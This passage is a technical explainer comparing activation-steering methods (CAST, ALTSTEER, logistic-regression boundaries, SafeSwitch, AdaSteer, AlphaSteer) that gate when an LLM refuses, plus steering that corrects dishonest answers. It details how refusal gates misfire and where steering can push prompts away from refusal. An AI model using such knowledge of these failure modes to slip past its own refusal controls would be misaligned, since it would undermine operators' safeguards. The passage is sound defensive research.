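$$s(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(h_l(x),\,v_l\big)$$

The gate fires if the average is above zero. This score keeps its sign, unlike CAST's, so there is no comparison direction to choose. The refusal vector is the average state for harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers.

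On a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, the gate had a hit rate of 76.5% and a precision of 95.9% on Llama, and 80.6% and 98.9% on Qwen. About 39% of the prompts were harmful, which implies false-trigger rates of about 2.1% and 0.6%. Llama solved 74.3% of the school maths problems with ALTSTEER, nearly the same share as without it. Using one layer instead of all of them worked much worse on Qwen, where the gate fired on every prompt. The last layer alone gave slightly higher F1 scores than the average on both models, but Kwon and colleagues preferred the average because it caused fewer false triggers.

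They describe zero as a boundary that needs no tuning. Some algebra shows when it would be a natural choice. Let μ₁ be the average state of the refused prompts and μ₂ that of the answered ones, so that *v* = μ₁ − μ₂. The point halfway between the averages has this dot product with *v*:

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}=\frac{|\mu_1|^2-|\mu_2|^2}{2}$$

It is zero only if the two averages are equally long, which may be roughly true for states from the same layer and token position but isn't guaranteed. Kwon and colleagues tested five thresholds, and zero gave the best F1 score on both models. The gate was still sensitive to the threshold. On Qwen, lowering it to −0.1 cut precision from 98.9% to 41.1%, and raising it to 0.1 cut the hit rate from 80.6% to 59.3%. Zero could therefore be a poor choice on another model and would need the same check as a searched threshold.

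The gate also works reasonably well in a short conversation. When Kwon and colleagues put a harmless question and answer on a related subject before each of 200 harmful requests, the share that triggered the gate fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. Although two turns are a mild test, the result is encouraging for scoring the last token, which avoids the dilution caused by averaging over all tokens.

ALTSTEER can't pick out legal or medical questions. It measures how strongly the prompt already activates the model's tendency to refuse, and a question about tenancy law normally doesn't. The method isn't meant to add refusals either. On Llama, it refused 92.3% of AdvBench requests, slightly fewer than the unsteered model. Its purpose is to make refusals more helpful, and it raised the share of answers to harmful requests that offer an explanation or a safe alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. (Of the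 answers that did so, 18% also contained some harmful information.)

A topic gate could use the same averaging, with a condition vector replacing each refusal vector and that layer's mean subtracted from the hidden state first. A score of zero would then fall between the topic and the other prompts by construction. Kwon and colleagues didn't test this, and an operator would still have to check the false-trigger rate.

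### Learning the boundary from labelled prompts

CAST finds the condition vector first and the threshold afterwards. *Logistic regression* finds both at once from labelled examples. It looks for a list of weights *w* and a number *b* that best predict whether a state *h* belongs to the category:

$$P(\text{category}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The boundary is where this probability equals one half. Measured along the direction of *w*, that is at

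$$m=-\frac{b}{|w|}$$

Logistic regression addresses two weaknesses of CAST's score. The intercept *b* accounts for the offset that all hidden states share, and the projection keeps its sign, so the category is always assigned to the upper side of the boundary. Logistic regression also uses the labels to look for a direction that separates the two groups, whereas PCA can pick one that has little to do with the category.

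Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use such a boundary to correct dishonest or dismissive answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They learn it from the average states of contrasting answers, then check each token separately and steer only those whose projection is below *m*. One version moves all such tokens to the same target value, taken from the honest examples. On MASK, a test of honesty, this version raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%.

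They didn't test refusal or topics, and their method, unlike CAST, uses the same direction to detect a problem and to correct it. A rule such as "if legal, then refuse" needs one direction for law and another for refusal, so an operator could adopt the learned boundary but would have to keep CAST's separate refusal vector.

A learned boundary can also misclassify unfamiliar text. With honesty steering on Llama, the version with a fixed target made the model worse at general tasks. Herbster and colleagues traced this to neutral text, such as exam questions, whose tokens had projections near or below the boundary, so the steering corrected the model for dishonesty on questions where honesty wasn't an issue. This resembles the maths failure of CAST's gate. In both cases, the likely reason is that the examples used to set the boundary contained nothing like the new text.

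SafeSwitch, one of the methods that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison, adds refusal when a trained classifier predicts from the model's internal states that the answer would be unsafe. On Llama, it left maths performance almost unchanged, with 73.8% of the school problems solved. But it reduced the share of safe but sensitive requests that the model answered from 93.6% to 78.8%, a larger drop than with CAST. So a trained gate can avoid false triggers on maths problems and still refuse many safe requests on sensitive topics. This test, too, covered only harmful and benign prompts.

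For a topic gate, a predicted probability has the advantage that one can adjust it for how common the topic is without repeating a search. Suppose the training data contained equal numbers of legal and other prompts, but a share π of real prompts is legal. The gate should then fire when

$$w\cdot h+b>\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

if it is to fire only where a legal prompt is more likely than not. For 5% legal prompts, the right-hand side is 2.94 instead of zero. The adjustment works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. With thousands of numbers per state and a few hundred examples, logistic regression can usually separate the training prompts perfectly and becomes far too confident, so it needs a penalty on large weights and a check on new prompts.

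### A graded push instead of a step

In CAST, a tiny difference in the score can decide between no steering and full steering. A graded gate makes the strength depend on how far the score is from the threshold. For a gate that fires below θ, one simple version is

$$h'=h+\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{(s-\theta)/\tau}}\,v$$

where τ sets how gradual the change is. With the demonstration's legal threshold of 0.038 and τ = 0.002, the request for a virtual legal assistant (score 0.0296) would get 99% of the full strength. The malpractice question (0.0352) would get 80%, and the short story about a cat (0.0394) would get 33%.

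One drawback of the graded gate is that it pushes the cat story in the example a third of the way towards refusal, while CAST leaves it alone. This push may have no visible effect, or it may produce an odd, hesitant story. The operator also has to choose two numbers instead of one. For a rule with a yes-or-no outcome, it is unclear whether a partial push is ever useful.

Herbster and colleagues use a different graded correction in the second version of their method, which mirrors a token's projection ρ across the boundary *m*:

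$$h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v\qquad\text{if }\rho<m$$

Here *v̂* is the learned direction with length 1. With α = 1 and a boundary at 2, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1 and a token at −1 moves to 5, so borderline tokens barely change. This version preserved the model's general abilities better than the fixed-target version, although its MASK score was lower, at 75.5%. This supports scaling the change by distance from the boundary to limit the damage from borderline mistakes, at least for honesty.

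Varying the steering strength helps much less when the score is badly wrong. AdaSteer, another method in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, adjusts its strength to the model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal. With AdaSteer, the share of school maths problems solved fell only from 74.6% to 71.8% on Llama, but from 82.9% to 7.4% on Qwen. These figures come from a rival group, whose settings may not have suited AdaSteer, but they still show that a variable strength doesn't by itself protect harmless prompts.

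### A transformation that leaves benign prompts alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, remove the threshold altogether. They criticise conditional steering, including CAST, for relying on hand-made conditions with no theoretical guarantee that benign prompts stay unaffected. Their method replaces the fixed refusal vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the hidden state:

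$$h'=h+\lambda\Delta h$$

Δ*h* is meant to be almost zero for benign prompts and almost equal to the refusal vector *r* for malicious ones. Sheng and colleagues build the matrix in two steps.

They first collect the last-token states of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix *H*_b and look for directions in which these states have no component. Together, such directions form the *null space*. A projection matrix *P* keeps only the part of a state that lies in the null space, so *PH*_b = 0. They then write Δ as *MP* and choose *M* so that the states of malicious prompts, *H*_m, produce the refusal vector:

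$$\min_M\;\lVert MPH_m-R\rVert^2+\beta\lVert MP\rVert^2$$

Each column of *R* is a copy of *r*, and β penalizes large entries that would fit the examples too closely. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the second is zero in all benign states. *P* then discards the first number. If a typical malicious state is (3, 2), the matrix learns (ignoring β) to return *r* multiplied by half the second number. It therefore returns *r* for (3, 2) and zero for any benign state, such as (5, 0).

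In the same example, a less typical benign state of (5, 0.2) gets a tenth of the usual push, which is probably harmless. Another less typical state, (5, −2), gets −*r*, a full push away from refusal, because reversing the part of the state that the matrix acts on always reverses the result. Nothing in the construction prevents a push away from refusal for prompts unlike those in either set.

The null-space approach still needs a kind of threshold. When there are more benign examples than dimensions, their hidden states usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space is empty or nearly empty. The operator then has to decide how little variation to treat as none. A strict limit protects benign prompts but may leave too few directions for detecting malicious ones, and a loose limit has the opposite effect. This is much the same trade-off as in choosing θ.

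Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse malicious prompts more consistently than earlier steering methods while largely preserving their general abilities. They built and tested it to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, not to refuse chosen topics. Kwon and colleagues mention AlphaSteer but leave it out of their comparison, so their maths results don't show whether it would have avoided CAST's failure.

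In principle, one could adapt the method by using legal prompts as *H*_m and everything else as *H*_b. The benign set would have to include near misses, such as requests to summarise news about a trial. But the hidden states of these near misses probably share many of the features that distinguish legal questions. Including more of them would therefore make the projection remove more of the legal direction, leaving less of it for detecting requests for legal advice.
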